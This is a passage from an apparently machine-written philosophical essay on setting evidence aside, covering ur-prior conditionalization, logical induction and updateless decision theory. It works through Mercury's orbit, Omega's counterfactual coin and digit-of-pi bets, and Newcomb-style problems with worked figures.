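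Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no trader whose strategy a computer can calculate reasonably fast will make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. So the credences eventually reflect any pattern such a trader could exploit. For digits of pi too far out to calculate in the time available, the algorithm learns to give each possible digit a credence of about 1/10, unless some quick method predicts them better. It also learns to give high credence to theorems from a reliable source before it has seen the proofs.

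An early stage of the logical induction algorithm is a real earlier state of logical ignorance. The credences at stage 1,000 are computable and do not depend on anything the algorithm proves later, so an agent can save them or recompute them from the program and the stage number. It does not need to imagine what it would have thought without a proof. This makes logical induction attractive for updateless decision theory, which may require an agent to judge a bet about mathematics by credences from before it knew the answer.

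However, the saved credences need not be coherent. They are guaranteed to obey the laws of probability only in the limit, so at any given stage the prices of a statement and its negation may not add up to 1. Very early prices may reflect little more than how the programmer set up the algorithm. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, so recalculating a late stage may be infeasible even when the program is available.

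The agent also has to decide how far back to go. If it returns to the stage before the algorithm learned a theorem, it also gives up every theorem learned later. The alternative is to run the algorithm again with only that theorem removed from the list. But if the list still contains the steps of the proof, the theorem's probability will soon rise again, just as the anomaly stayed probable for the physicist who set aside Le Verrier's calculation and kept Newcomb's and Doolittle's. To keep the probability low, the agent would have to remove those steps too, and many other proofs may use them.

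## Using a fixed prior instead of a remembered state

Some Bayesians think an agent can set a fact aside without returning to a past state, so it doesn't need to save its old credences or recompute an early stage of its reasoning. On their view, a single probability function, called an *ur-prior*, determines what the agent should believe on any body of evidence, including evidence it has never had. The agent sets the fact aside by conditioning this function on the rest of its evidence.

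### Conditioning on everything else

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, gives the general form of the rule. Write u for the ur-prior and K for everything the agent currently has as evidence. Under *ur-prior conditionalization*,

credence in H = u(H given K)

Ordinary conditionalization starts from the agent's most recent credences, while this rule starts from u every time. Suppose someone learns that a fair coin landed heads and later forgets it. Ordinary conditionalization requires this person to stay certain of heads. Under the new rule, the credence in heads returns to 1/2 because K no longer contains the result. The rule also corrects earlier updating mistakes, because it does not use yesterday's credences to compute today's.

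Setting a fact aside works like forgetting it, except that the agent drops the fact only from a calculation. If the agent's total evidence K consists of E and the remaining evidence B, and u is the fixed prior, then its actual credence in H is u(H given B and E), and its credence without E is u(H given B). E supports H if the first credence is higher.

The agent knows the die shows a low number (1, 2 or 3) and has heard from a friend that it is not a 6. If u gives each face 1/6, the credence in an odd number is 2/3 with both pieces of evidence and 3/5 with the friend's report alone. If the agent learned that the number was low before hearing from the friend, it never held the credence of 3/5, but it can still calculate that credence from u. Skyrms's diary allows the same calculation, but only for an agent that wrote down its starting credences.

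Meacham follows Maher, and Eells and Fitelson, in letting the context of a question determine which background evidence to include in B, so B need not contain everything except E. The man who found deer droppings and then an antler can therefore leave out both finds and keep his general knowledge of deer, though he still has to recognize that the question calls for this.

### Where the agent would find the function

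The rule helps only if the agent has some access to u, and philosophers have understood u in several ways.

The fixed prior might be the agent's *initial credences*. These are a past state, so the agent needs a record of them, and they may already take account of the fact E. Meacham imagines a robot that already has E programmed into its memory when it is first switched on. Its initial credence in E is 1, so it has no earlier credences that leave E out.

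Or u might be the credences the agent should have with *no evidence*. Meacham treats this as a less specific version of the other readings, because whatever u is, an agent with no evidence should have credences equal to it. This description doesn't tell the agent how to find u, and on some accounts of evidence, every agent always has some evidence.

On the *functional* reading, u is any function that yields the agent's credences at every time when conditioned on its evidence at that time. Nothing in the agent's mind has to correspond to u, so this reading requires very little of the agent. But the agent cannot consult u, and too many functions may fit. Consider an agent that has been certain of E all its life and has a credence of 0.6 in H. Priors A and B, which both led to 0.6, fit this agent equally well, even though E supports H on A and counts against it on B. Meacham notes that amnesia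 would narrow the choice. If the agent lost all its evidence and its credence in E fell to 0.5, only functions that give E a probability of 0.5 would fit.

Finally, u might represent the agent's *evidential standards*, its present view of what various bodies of evidence support. These standards are part of the agent's current mental state, so this reading is the most likely to provide a function it can consult. Meacham says the standards could be, among other things, the agent's dispositions to form credences or its beliefs about which credences it ought to form.

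The choice between these two matters for Schreiber, the novelist who would stop treating popularity as evidence of importance if he didn't know that his own books were popular. A single function must give one value to the probability that his books are important given that they are popular, so it can't match both his actual disposition and the one he would have without that knowledge. His beliefs about what people ought to think don't conflict in this way, and those are the standards he wants to apply.

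Meacham favours a version in which the agent should use the rational function closest to its actual standards. He grants that this requires a measure of closeness, which he does not supply. If several rational functions are equally close, one formulation of the rule lets the agent use different ones on different days, so it could set aside the same fact twice and get different answers. Standards can also change, and a physicist who has come to value simplicity more will judge Mercury's anomaly by the new ones. That suits someone assessing a theory now, but an agent that wants to know what it would have decided years ago needs its old standards, which again requires a record.

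### The objective version and Mercury's orbit

Objective Bayesians make u independent of anyone's opinions, so they don't need access to a particular mind. They treat probability as a relation between claims, like entailment but with degrees. Rosenkrantz applies this view to old evidence in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*. The probability of E given a hypothesis is a timeless relation between the two, so learning E does not change it. The probability of E itself averages these probabilities over a set of rival hypotheses, and it is below 1 unless E is a necessary truth. According to Rosenkrantz, Glymour readily conceded that old evidence is no problem for this position.

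Howson adopted it after he gave up the subjective theory. He uses an image from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, a robot that computes how plausible any claim is given any stated information. Let M be Mercury's anomaly and C the rest of the relevant physics of 1915. The robot first works out the odds on general relativity given C, and then adds M:

odds given M and C = odds given C × P(M given relativity and C) / P(M given the classical theory and C)

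The robot calculates the probability of M given C, which stays the same after M becomes known. It is not pretending to doubt something it knows, so Howson's charge of incoherence against the counterfactual approach does not apply here.

Relativity predicts 43 seconds of arc per century, which is within the margin of error of the observed 45 ± 5, so Howson sets the probability of M given relativity at 1. The classical theory predicted no unexplained advance, and the observed value differs from zero by nine times the margin of error. Howson calls the probability of M given the classical theory extremely small but gives no figure.

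The calculation needs a probability for M on the classical theory. If 5 seconds of arc is the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, an advance of 45 seconds or more would appear by chance less than once in a billion billion times. A physicist should not have assigned M so low a probability, because unseen matter near the sun or a mistake in the mathematics could also have produced the gap. The table therefore uses three assumed values. Each entry is the credence in relativity after M is added, assuming that one of the two theories is true.

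| Credence in relativity without M | Classical probability of M: 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.991 | 0.99999 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.910 | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.990 |

M raises the credence in relativity in every case in the table. If the classical probability of M is 0.001, a physicist who starts at 0.1 or 0.01 ends up confident of relativity, while one who starts at 0.0001 still thinks it probably false. If it is one in a million, all three end up confident. The starting credence matters little as long as it is much larger than the classical probability of M.

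Howson accepts that the prior cannot be left out. He imagines someone who combines the recorded result of 100 coin tosses with the claim that most of the moon is made of green cheese. This combined hypothesis makes the result certain, while the fair-coin hypothesis does not, so the likelihood ratio favours the combined hypothesis. Only a very low prior prevents the absurd conclusion.

For relativity, he thinks the prior only has to be non-negligible. He cites the theory's simplicity and unity, and he argues that physicists would not have accepted it so quickly after the early tests unless they already had some confidence in it. The argument from simplicity is reasonable, but the one from the physicists' behaviour is weaker because they knew about Mercury when they formed their opinions of the theory. Inferring what they thought of it apart from M requires solving the problem that the objective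 version was supposed to avoid.

The likelihoods can also depend on a choice of prior. In an example from Rosenkrantz, Ptolemy's astronomy places the centre of Venus's epicycle, the small circle on which the planet moves, somewhere on the line between the earth and the sun. The Copernican theory in effect places it at the sun. Rosenkrantz divides the positions Ptolemy allowed into three, and telescopic observations of Venus's phases showed that the one Copernicus required was correct. If the three are equally probable on Ptolemy's theory, the observation favours Copernicus by 3 to 1. Different probabilities would give a different ratio. The classical theory of Mercury had similar freedom, since it allowed hidden planets of many sizes and orbits. The probability assigned to those planets largely determines which column of the table is right.

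### Degrees of support and degrees of belief

The philosopher James Hawthorne argued in 2005 that Bayesians need two functions, one for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and another for how confident an agent is in it. Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, describes how Hawthorne connects them. An agent that is unsure of its evidence should average the support that each possible body of evidence gives the hypothesis, weighted by the agent's confidence in that evidence.

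In the die example, a low number supports an odd number to degree 2/3 and a high number supports it to degree 1/3, whatever the agent knows. As the agent becomes surer that the number is low, its credence in an odd number moves toward 2/3, but both degrees of support stay the same.

Howson objects that Hawthorne leaves agents too free in choosing priors. A follower of Karl Popper who gives every general hypothesis a prior of 0 would still give relativity a probability of 0 after M. Howson also doubts that the belief function adds anything, but he seems wrong about this, because an agent needs the function when it is unsure of its evidence. The function also describes Omega's gambler well, who is certain that the coin landed tails even though the rules of the game support tails only to degree 1/2.

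Hawthorne lets priors be degrees of belief. Climenhaga argues that they too are degrees of support, and that ordinary reasoning about old evidence shows this. In his first case, Clark draws a white ball from an urn of three balls, each black or white, and puts it back. Only then does he learn that someone chose the urn by a coin flip between urn 1, with one white ball, and urn 2, with two. He works out the probability that he has urn 1:

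(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3

This is clearly right, but Clark never had a credence of 1/3 in drawing white from urn 1. Before the draw he hadn't thought of the two urns, and afterwards he was certain that he had drawn white.

One could reply that 1/3 is the credence Clark would or should have had at the start of his life. To answer this, Climenhaga describes Ernest, who came out of such an urn as a newborn, holding a white ball, and knew it was white before he had any credences. Ernest can do Clark's calculation when he later learns about the coin flip, even though his first credences already gave the white ball a probability of 1.

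The last case raises a problem for the suggestion that these probabilities are an ideal reasoner's credences. Conrad learns that God drew a ball from one of the two urns and let conscious life evolve only if it was white. Any rational agent able to think about this is certain that conscious life exists. The probability that the ball came from urn 1 is still 1/3, and Conrad can work out that it would be 2/3 if nothing were conscious, although nobody could have evidence that nothing is conscious. Climenhaga considers an ideal reasoner with no evidence, but replies that some thoughts may be impossible without evidence. For example, perhaps nobody can have the concept of consciousness without knowing that they are conscious.

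He adds that these calculations follow the order of explanation, regardless of the order of learning. The contents of the urn explain the colour of the ball, so the probability of white given urn 1 is easy to find. If Clark instead treated the story about the coin flip as the new evidence, he would need the probability that someone chose between these two urns by a coin flip, given that he has urn 1, and he has no idea what that is.

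The cases are a convincing argument against the view that the agent must look up, or imagine, credences from some earlier time. They show less about the Mercury case, because the physics of 1915 does not fix the probabilities as the contents of an urn do. Climenhaga's conclusion is about what kind of thing a probability is, and he leaves open whether degrees of support are always precise and whether there is only one correct set of them.

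### If the first function is arbitrary

That openness leads to Huber's objection that if we measure support by the change from an agent's first credence in H to their current credence, an arbitrary first credence function can produce almost any degree of support.

Suppose an agent now has a credence of 0.9 in E, and its credence in H is 0.6 given E and 0.2 given not-E. Its credence in H is therefore 0.56. Suppose also that its credences have changed only through changes in its credence in E, following Jeffrey's rule. If it started with a credence of 0.1 in E, its credence in H started at 0.24 and has risen by 0.32. If it started with 0.5 in E, its credence in H has risen by 0.16. If it started with 0.95 in E, its credence in H started at 0.58 and has fallen by 0.02. The agent's present credences are compatible with all three histories.

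Bayesians often answer complaints about arbitrary priors by pointing out that agents with different priors tend to agree once they have enough evidence. Huber replies that this doesn't help here, because even two agents who come to agree completely still measure support from their own initial probability functions, which differ. The only solution he sees is an objective or logical prior, and the difficulty of finding one led people to the subjective theory.

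Objective Bayesians have only a partial answer. Howson admits that attempts to define a neutral prior have run into paradoxes, and he settles for rough constraints such as simplicity. These are enough when the likelihood ratio is very large, but he accepts that the result will be indeterminate when the ratio is modest. An agent could also report only what every reasonable function implies, as Maher suggested for counterfactual credences. In the Mercury table, the agent could then say that M supports relativity, but not exactly how much.

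Huber's objection also conflates two complaints, that the function is arbitrary and that an agent can adjust it to get the answer it likes. Even if the function is arbitrary, an agent with a record of its first function, or with definite standards now, cannot adjust it in this way. Another agent with a different function may get a different answer, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how strongly M really supports relativity. It is less serious for an agent that wants to know what follows from its own outlook without E. This leaves open which prior an updateless agent should use, but the agent does not need one that everyone shares.

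### What the agent still has to supply

Even with the right function, the agent must identify the rest of its evidence, but the rule removes part of this difficulty. Chihara's puzzle about "low or 5" arises for an agent that deletes a belief and must then decide whether to keep the beliefs that followed from it. An agent that conditions u on the rest of its evidence recalculates all its beliefs, so "low or 5" loses its certainty along with "low", unless the agent has separate evidence for it.

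Evidence that the agent would not have without E is harder to deal with. If Newcomb's and Doolittle's calculations remain in B, for example, the anomaly stays probable. Howson raised entanglement as an objection to the counterfactual approach, but it applies to his robot too, since someone has to write out the physics of 1915 without M. The ur-prior determines how probable M is on any given version of C, but not which version to use.

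The agent also has to know what its evidence is. Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, argues that any attempt to justify the rule as a way to have accurate credences must assume that the agent is certain, independently of all its empirical evidence, that its evidence will always be true and that introspection will always reveal exactly what that evidence is. People rarely have an exact list of their evidence. They often remember a conclusion long after forgetting what led them to it, and then they cannot tell whether it depended on E.

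Finally, a finite agent may not have an ur-prior represented anywhere. Thirty claims that can each be true or false independently of the others have more than a billion combinations, and a prior over them must give each combination a probability. Rosenkrantz quotes Glymour's doubt that we have probabilities "of a sufficiently global kind" to connect evidence with theory in many scientific cases. Rosenkrantz partly agrees, and cites a woman who claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. If she is guessing, and knows that four of eight cups had the milk first, her chance of sorting all eight correctly is 1 in 70. Nobody can calculate her chance if she has some unspecified skill. In such cases Rosenkrantz recommends an informal comparison, such as asking how many of the possible results would have fitted her claim as well as the actual one.

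A short rule can sometimes represent a large function. For example, two numbers specify a beta prior over a coin's unknown bias. An agent also needs only the part of u that is relevant to its question. Omega's gambler can work with just two possibilities and the rules of the game.

For a question like Mercury's, an agent without such a rule has to work out its standards when someone asks for them. It may be able to combine definite views about simplicity, measurement error and hidden planets into an estimate. But it forms that estimate while knowing E, and the definition of an ur-prior does not prevent this knowledge from influencing the result.

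## What an updateless agent needs from an earlier state

A physicist's estimate of how strongly Mercury's anomaly supports general relativity changes whenever the reconstructed credences change. Omega's gambler only has to choose between paying and refusing, so an error in the reconstruction matters only if it reverses that choice. Depending on the offer, reversing it could take a very large error or a tiny one.

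### The updateless rule

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) considers an AI whose decision algorithm receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats each way the world might be as a computer program that runs this algorithm as a part. The choice of Y affects every program that runs the algorithm on X, including one in which somebody runs a copy to predict what the AI will do. For each possible output, the AI estimates the probability of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's *utility* (a number for how much the AI values it) and adds up the results. It returns the output with the highest total.

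The agent never conditions on X. If a program never runs the algorithm on X and its course does not depend on the algorithm's output, it adds the same amount to the total for every possible output, so the agent can ignore the program without assigning it probability zero.

Dai later found a flaw in choosing outputs one at a time, which *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates with a small game. An agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if it would have chosen differently after the other result. If its prior leads it to expect that it would have taken the $10, the original rule can tell it to take the $10 now. In 2010 Dai changed the rule so that the agent chooses a whole policy, and the best policy is to take $20 either way. If P₀ is the earlier state and w is a possible course of events, the new rule scores each policy as follows:

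value of policy = sum over all w of P₀(w given the policy) × utility of w

The agent then follows the policy with the highest value. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that the calculation does not depend on any input. An agent that remembers the best policy never has to calculate an expected utility again.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one by one from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who conditionalized would give the same answers.

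The two methods agree whenever the agent's action after an observation affects only the cases in which it makes that observation. The value of a policy then splits into separate terms, one for each observation x:

value of policy = sum over all x of P₀(x) × expected utility, given x, of what the policy prescribes for x

Within each term, P₀(x) multiplies every option equally, so it cannot affect which option is best. The agent can use its present credences and forget the earlier ones. But in Omega's game, the gambler's choice after tails affects the payoff after heads. The agent then has to know how probable the two results were and what would have happened after the one it did not see, both of which conditionalizing erases.

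The agent also needs a view about how its policy affects other people's predictions and choices. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats this as a separate question from whether the agent updates. An *evidential* theory treats a choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, while a *causal* theory counts only what the choice brings about. Either kind can be updateless, so two agents with the same earlier state can prefer different policies. In one example, the updateless evidential agent cooperates and the updateless causal agent defects.

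### The same idea in academic philosophy

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, arrived at a similar rule by asking what an agent would have bound itself to do. In one example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 unit to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking the current piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends at 1 − 10 = −9.

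If Eve could irrevocably bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne conclude that the case shows how useful this ability is and does not count against standard decision theory. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying Eve would be fine in a different situation. The excuse might work if every theory led her to disaster, but a theory that tells her to do what she would have bound herself to do avoids it.

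Meacham calls the resulting rule *cohesive decision theory*. Under it, the agent ranks complete strategies by its initial credences and initial utilities, then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. An agent whose values have changed would therefore have to recover its old values as well as its old credences. Meacham also thinks it would be arbitrary to use the credences the agent happened to have first, and prefers an ur-prior, which the agent may be unable to consult.

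A second version of the theory asks for less. The agent uses its present utilities and averages over what it now thinks its initial credences might have been:

value of strategy = sum over candidate initial credences of (present credence in the candidate × expected utility of the strategy by that candidate)

An agent that has lost its records can apply this formula. In Omega's game, it needs only the expected value of its earlier credence in heads, because the value of paying is linear in that credence. If the agent thinks the credence was equally likely to have been 0.3 or 0.7, it can act as if it had been 0.5.

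### How much error the gambler can afford

Let h be the earlier credence in heads. If the gambler's policy is to pay on tails, and Omega predicts perfectly, its value compared with refusing is

h × 10,000 − (1 − h) × 100

With h = 0.5, this comes to $4,950. Paying is better whenever h is greater than 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. A gambler who reconstructed the earlier credence as 0.05 instead of 0.5 would still correctly choose to pay, despite the large error.

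In general, paying is better when h exceeds the payment divided by the sum of the payment and the prize, so a smaller prize requires a higher h.

| Prize on heads | Paying is best if h exceeds | Value of paying if h = 0.5 | Value of paying if h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.0099 | +$4,950 | +$3,940 |
| $1,000 | 0.091 | +$450 | +$340 |
| $120 | 0.455 | +$10 | −$12 |

With a prize of $120, an agent that reconstructs its earlier probability as 0.4 instead of 0.5 reverses its choice. Judged by the true earlier state, this mistake loses only $10 on average. But an agent that repeats it across many such offers, each about a different event, can lose a lot.

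The table's figures apply only if Omega never errs. If it can err, let d be how much more likely Omega is, after heads, to predict payment for a gambler who is disposed to pay than for one who is not. The expected prize is then multiplied by d. With a fair coin, paying is worthwhile if d is above 0.01 for the $10,000 prize, or above 0.83 for the $120 prize. If Omega is equally accurate about gamblers who would pay and gamblers who would not, it has to be right about 92 per cent of the time for paying to be worthwhile in the $120 game.

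*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) examines the same dependence in Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave another containing $1,000. The paper compares decision theories by the average amount an agent would get with each one. At one extreme, the agent's theory completely determines the prediction, so an agent whose theory recommends taking one box gets a million dollars. At the other, the theory has no effect on the prediction, so an agent whose theory recommends taking both boxes gets $1,000 more than one who takes only the closed box. Omega's gambler needs to know where the game lies between these extremes, and cannot learn this from the probability of heads.

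An agent might not need the reconstruction if Omega predicts its choice by simulating the agent. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents following ordinary theories can also decide to pay if they take seriously the possibility that they are inside the simulation. Suppose Omega runs one simulation, only after heads, and shows the simulated gambler a coin that has landed tails. Someone who sees tails could then be the real gambler after tails or the simulated one after heads. With a fair coin these are equally likely, and paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, provided that the simulated gambler cares about the real one's money. The gambler's present credence in being simulated equals the earlier credence in heads. But Omega may predict from a personality test instead, and then the gambler has no simulation to be uncertain about, so this argument for paying doesn't apply.

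### Why the errors favour refusal

A fair coin is an easy case because its probability is given in the rules of the game. Suppose instead that Omega's offer depends on a football match. Omega would have paid $120 if the home team had won, and asks for $100 because the team lost. Before the match, the gambler had a credence of 0.5 in a home win but did not write it down, and now has to estimate that credence while knowing the score.

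The present credence in a home win is 0. If the estimate of the earlier credence, 0.5, gives the present one a weight of k, the result is (1 − k) × 0.5. In the $120 game, the agent switches from paying to refusing once k exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With a prize of $10,000, k would have to exceed 98 per cent. How large k is for a person or a computer system is an empirical question, but this error always lowers the estimate, because Omega asks for money only when the team has lost.

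Random errors are easier to deal with than systematic ones. Suppose the gambler's estimates are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Relying on a single estimate, the gambler refuses about 27 per cent of the time, and averaging several makes refusal rarer. If knowing the result shifts the range to between 0.3 and 0.5, the gambler refuses 77 per cent of the time on a single estimate. Averaging many then makes refusal almost certain, because the average settles at 0.4, which is low enough for the gambler to refuse.

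This bias also costs the gambler money when the home team wins. Omega predicts that hindsight would have made the gambler refuse if the team had lost, so it withholds the $120, even though the gambler never had the chance to make that mistake.

Even flawless reasoning can produce the bias. Suppose the gambler remembers only that the earlier credence in a home win was 0.2 or 0.8, and before hearing the score would have thought these equally likely. Suppose also that the gambler's forecasts are usually accurate, so that teams given a credence of 0.8 win four times in five. The loss is then good evidence that the forecast was 0.2. By Bayes' theorem the probability of this rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the average of the two candidates falls from 0.5 to

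0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Meacham's second formula uses the agent's present credences about its initial ones, so it gives paying a value of 0.32 × 120 − 0.68 × 100, or about −$30. If the gambler had ignored the score, the average forecast would have been 0.5 and paying would have been worth $10. Although the forecast was probably 0.2, using this conclusion makes the decision depend on the score, so an updateless agent must also ignore the outcome when it estimates what it used to think.

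In forum comments on these theories, Jesse Clifton recommends something close to Meacham's formula. If the ideal agent would act on a prior that a real agent cannot compute, the real agent should act on its expectation of which act that prior would favour. Clifton concedes that it is very unclear how to form such expectations, though this is equally true of expectations about an ideal agent that updates. In the football example, the agent must also form these expectations without using the score, because expectations that use it will systematically favour refusal.

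Hindsight can also make paying look better. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, describes a blackmailer who can predict people almost perfectly and threatens to release embarrassing information unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat costs the blackmailer a little, so only people who would pay receive one. Judged from the earlier state, the best policy is to refuse. A victim who lets knowledge of the threat influence the calculation will be drawn towards paying. In both games, the error favours the action that looks best once the agent knows what has happened.

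### How far back to go

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defines an updateless agent as one that follows the policy that is best "with respect to some prior", but the definition doesn't specify which prior. If the gambler's credence that the home team would win was 0.5 a month before the match and 0.42 the day before, after its best player was injured, then in the $120 game the earlier credence favours paying and the later one favours refusing. The choice of date changes the action here, whereas for the physicist who had to choose a date for Mercury's anomaly, it changed the degree of support.

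A discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* shows how the argument for an earlier date can be repeated. Suppose someone who is unsure about updatelessness resolves to think it over for some years and, if it turns out to be right, to become updateless with respect to today's prior. When that time comes, they could reflect that at 15 they would have made the same resolution about the prior they had then, if they had known about the idea. Their failure to do so looks like a historical accident, which they can now correct. The same reasoning works at 14, and it gives no reason to stop before the credences of someone with no evidence at all.

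One stopping point is the moment when the agent adopts the rule, which is practical because the agent can start keeping records then. The agent also keeps its past knowledge, so a gambler who adopted the rule on Monday would pay after a toss seen on Tuesday but refuse to pay for one seen on Sunday. This preserves what the agent knows, but it gives up any bargain that depended on facts it had already learned. Going further back makes more of these bargains available, but the agent then has to judge them with less knowledge of how the world works.

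### A prior that stays fixed

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, describes a drawback of always using the same prior. Updateless decision theory works well in a well-defined problem to which the prior gives a high probability, but in some senses it does not learn. The agent in the urn example does respond to evidence. The problem is that possibilities the agent has since ruled out keep their old weight in the calculation.

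Suppose the earlier state gives a probability of 0.001 to a strange world in which a powerful being predicts how people would act in our world, and pays $10 million to anyone who would turn down a free $100 here. The agent knows for certain that it is in our world, and someone offers it $100. An ordinary Bayesian takes the money. An updateless agent calculates expected rewards using the earlier state's probabilities, and gets 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000 for a policy of refusing and less than $100 for a policy of accepting. So it refuses, and it will keep refusing no matter how much evidence it gathers that the strange world does not exist.

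A being who rewards people for taking the money would cancel this out only if it were almost exactly as probable, because a difference of one in a hundred thousand between the two probabilities is worth $100. One could also reply that the prior is at fault. An ordinary Bayesian who began life convinced that heaven rewards people for avoiding apples would avoid them too, and sensible priors give such ideas very little weight. This is a fair point, but an updateless agent depends more on its prior. Evidence can correct many of an ordinary Bayesian's early mistakes, but when an updateless agent learns that it does not live in the strange world, the value of its policy stays the same.

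The difficulty therefore now lies in choosing the prior. An updateless agent never has to avoid information, since the best policy uses what the agent learns wherever this helps. But the earlier state determines where this seems to help, and two agents with different earlier states can disagree. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If each driver's prior implies that the other will give way to someone who is committed, both will adopt a policy of never swerving and crash, even though each followed the best policy according to their own prior.

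*Open-minded updatelessness* lets the agent revise its prior in some ways without fully updating on its evidence. According to Clifton, who helped formulate it, the agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered or finds better principles for setting priors. The agent then follows the policy that would have looked best if it had been aware of everything from the start.

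Suppose that winning at chicken is worth 10, swerving is worth 0, and a crash is worth −100. A driver who has never considered that some opponents never swerve expects to gain 10 by committing to drive straight. If 20 per cent of opponents never swerve, the commitment is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and the driver should swerve. If only 5 per cent never swerve, it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the open-minded driver should drive straight, even against an opponent who never swerves.

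The driver may first think of stubborn opponents when one is approaching, and must then estimate how common they would have seemed beforehand. Wenmackers and Romeijn's physicist faced the same task when choosing a credence for a new theory after learning the evidence for it. Clifton argues that this kind of revision gives other agents a reason to point out only things that the agent would have wanted to know in advance. That holds if the agent gives the new possibility the credence it would have had earlier. If the driver overestimates how common stubborn opponents are after meeting one, everyone else has a reason to look stubborn.

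### Bets on a digit of pi

Omega could use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. It would have paid the prize if the digit had been even, and it asks for $100 because the digit is odd. The gambler has since calculated the digit, and needs credences from before the calculation to see any reason to pay. A saved early stage of logical induction could supply a credence close to 0.5 that the digit is even.

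The agent also has to judge the policy from this same early state, which requires a different kind of mathematical knowledge. In Dai's model, the agent has to examine the code of Omega's prediction program and work out how the program's output depends on the agent's own output. This is a mathematical question, as is the value of the digit. The following table uses invented credences to show how the value of paying could change as the gambler learns more mathematics. The third column gives the gambler's estimate of d, the effect of a disposition to pay on Omega's prediction.

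| State of the gambler's mathematics | Credence that the digit is even | Estimate of d | Value of paying, $10,000 prize | Value of paying, $120 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very early | 0.5 | 0 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 0.9 | +$4,450 | +$4 |
| After calculating the digit | 0 | 1 | −$100 | −$100 |

At the earliest stage, the gambler is ignorant enough to bargain about the digit but cannot see that paying is connected to the prize. After calculating the digit, the gambler understands the connection but knows that there was no prize to win. The gambler has reason to pay only at an intermediate stage, after understanding the connection but before learning the digit, and this stage may never occur if the gambler learned the digit first. The gambler could then try to combine early ignorance of the digit with later knowledge of the program, but would have to remove every calculation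 from which the digit follows.

How Omega chose the digit also matters. If it looked for an odd digit before making the offer, there was never any chance of a prize, and a credence of 0.5 in an even digit would lead the gambler to overvalue paying. The problem is much easier if someone picked the position at random. About half the digits in a long stretch of pi are even, so a logically omniscient gambler would still have given an even digit a probability of about 0.5 before learning the position. The gambler can set aside which position came up and keep all mathematical knowledge, so the bet differs from the coin toss only in how one reads off the result.

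A digit of pi is fixed from the start, so the gambler has to give weight to a case that could never have occurred. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* raises the same problem for a coin whose fall was physically determined. An agent that updates will ignore the impossible result once it knows the actual one, even if it evaluates whole dispositions rather than single acts. Someone who finds it reasonable to pay when a coin toss decided the outcome can still doubt whether a person should give up $100 because of what would have happened if pi had been different.

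### Accepting a loss with open eyes

The most direct objection to updateless choice is that the agent knows it is making itself worse off. The philosopher Will MacAskill devised an extreme case, which *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents in simplified form. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right one will cover the room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left one contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. Omega put the bomb there only if it predicted that the person would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

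Judged from the earlier state, a policy of taking the left box almost guarantees that the box will be empty and nobody will have to clean, with a one in a trillion trillion chance of dying. A policy of taking the right box makes hours of cleaning almost certain. The left-box policy is therefore better unless burning to death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. A person who follows it takes the left box even after seeing a live bomb inside.

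Wolfgang Schwarz makes the underlying objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. People who take one box usually end up richer, but Schwarz holds that this does not make their choice rational, because he judges an act by what it gets the agent in the situation the agent is in. Yudkowsky and Soares instead judge a pattern of behaviour by how well people who follow it do.

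Meacham answers a similar complaint, that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, by saying that it is circular if "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility now. That is correct, but it gives someone who cares only about the present act no reason to change. A gambler who refuses Omega keeps $100 and has not miscalculated anything. The case for paying depends on the view that a good agent carries out the policy it would have chosen, even in cases where the policy does badly.

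Having to reconstruct an earlier credence strengthens the objection when the margin is small. The gambler is certain of the $100 loss, but the compensating gain depends on an estimate of that credence. With a prize of $10,000, the estimate is very unlikely to be wrong enough to matter. With a prize of $120, the gambler gives up $100 for a policy whose advantage disappears if the estimate is about 0.05 too high.

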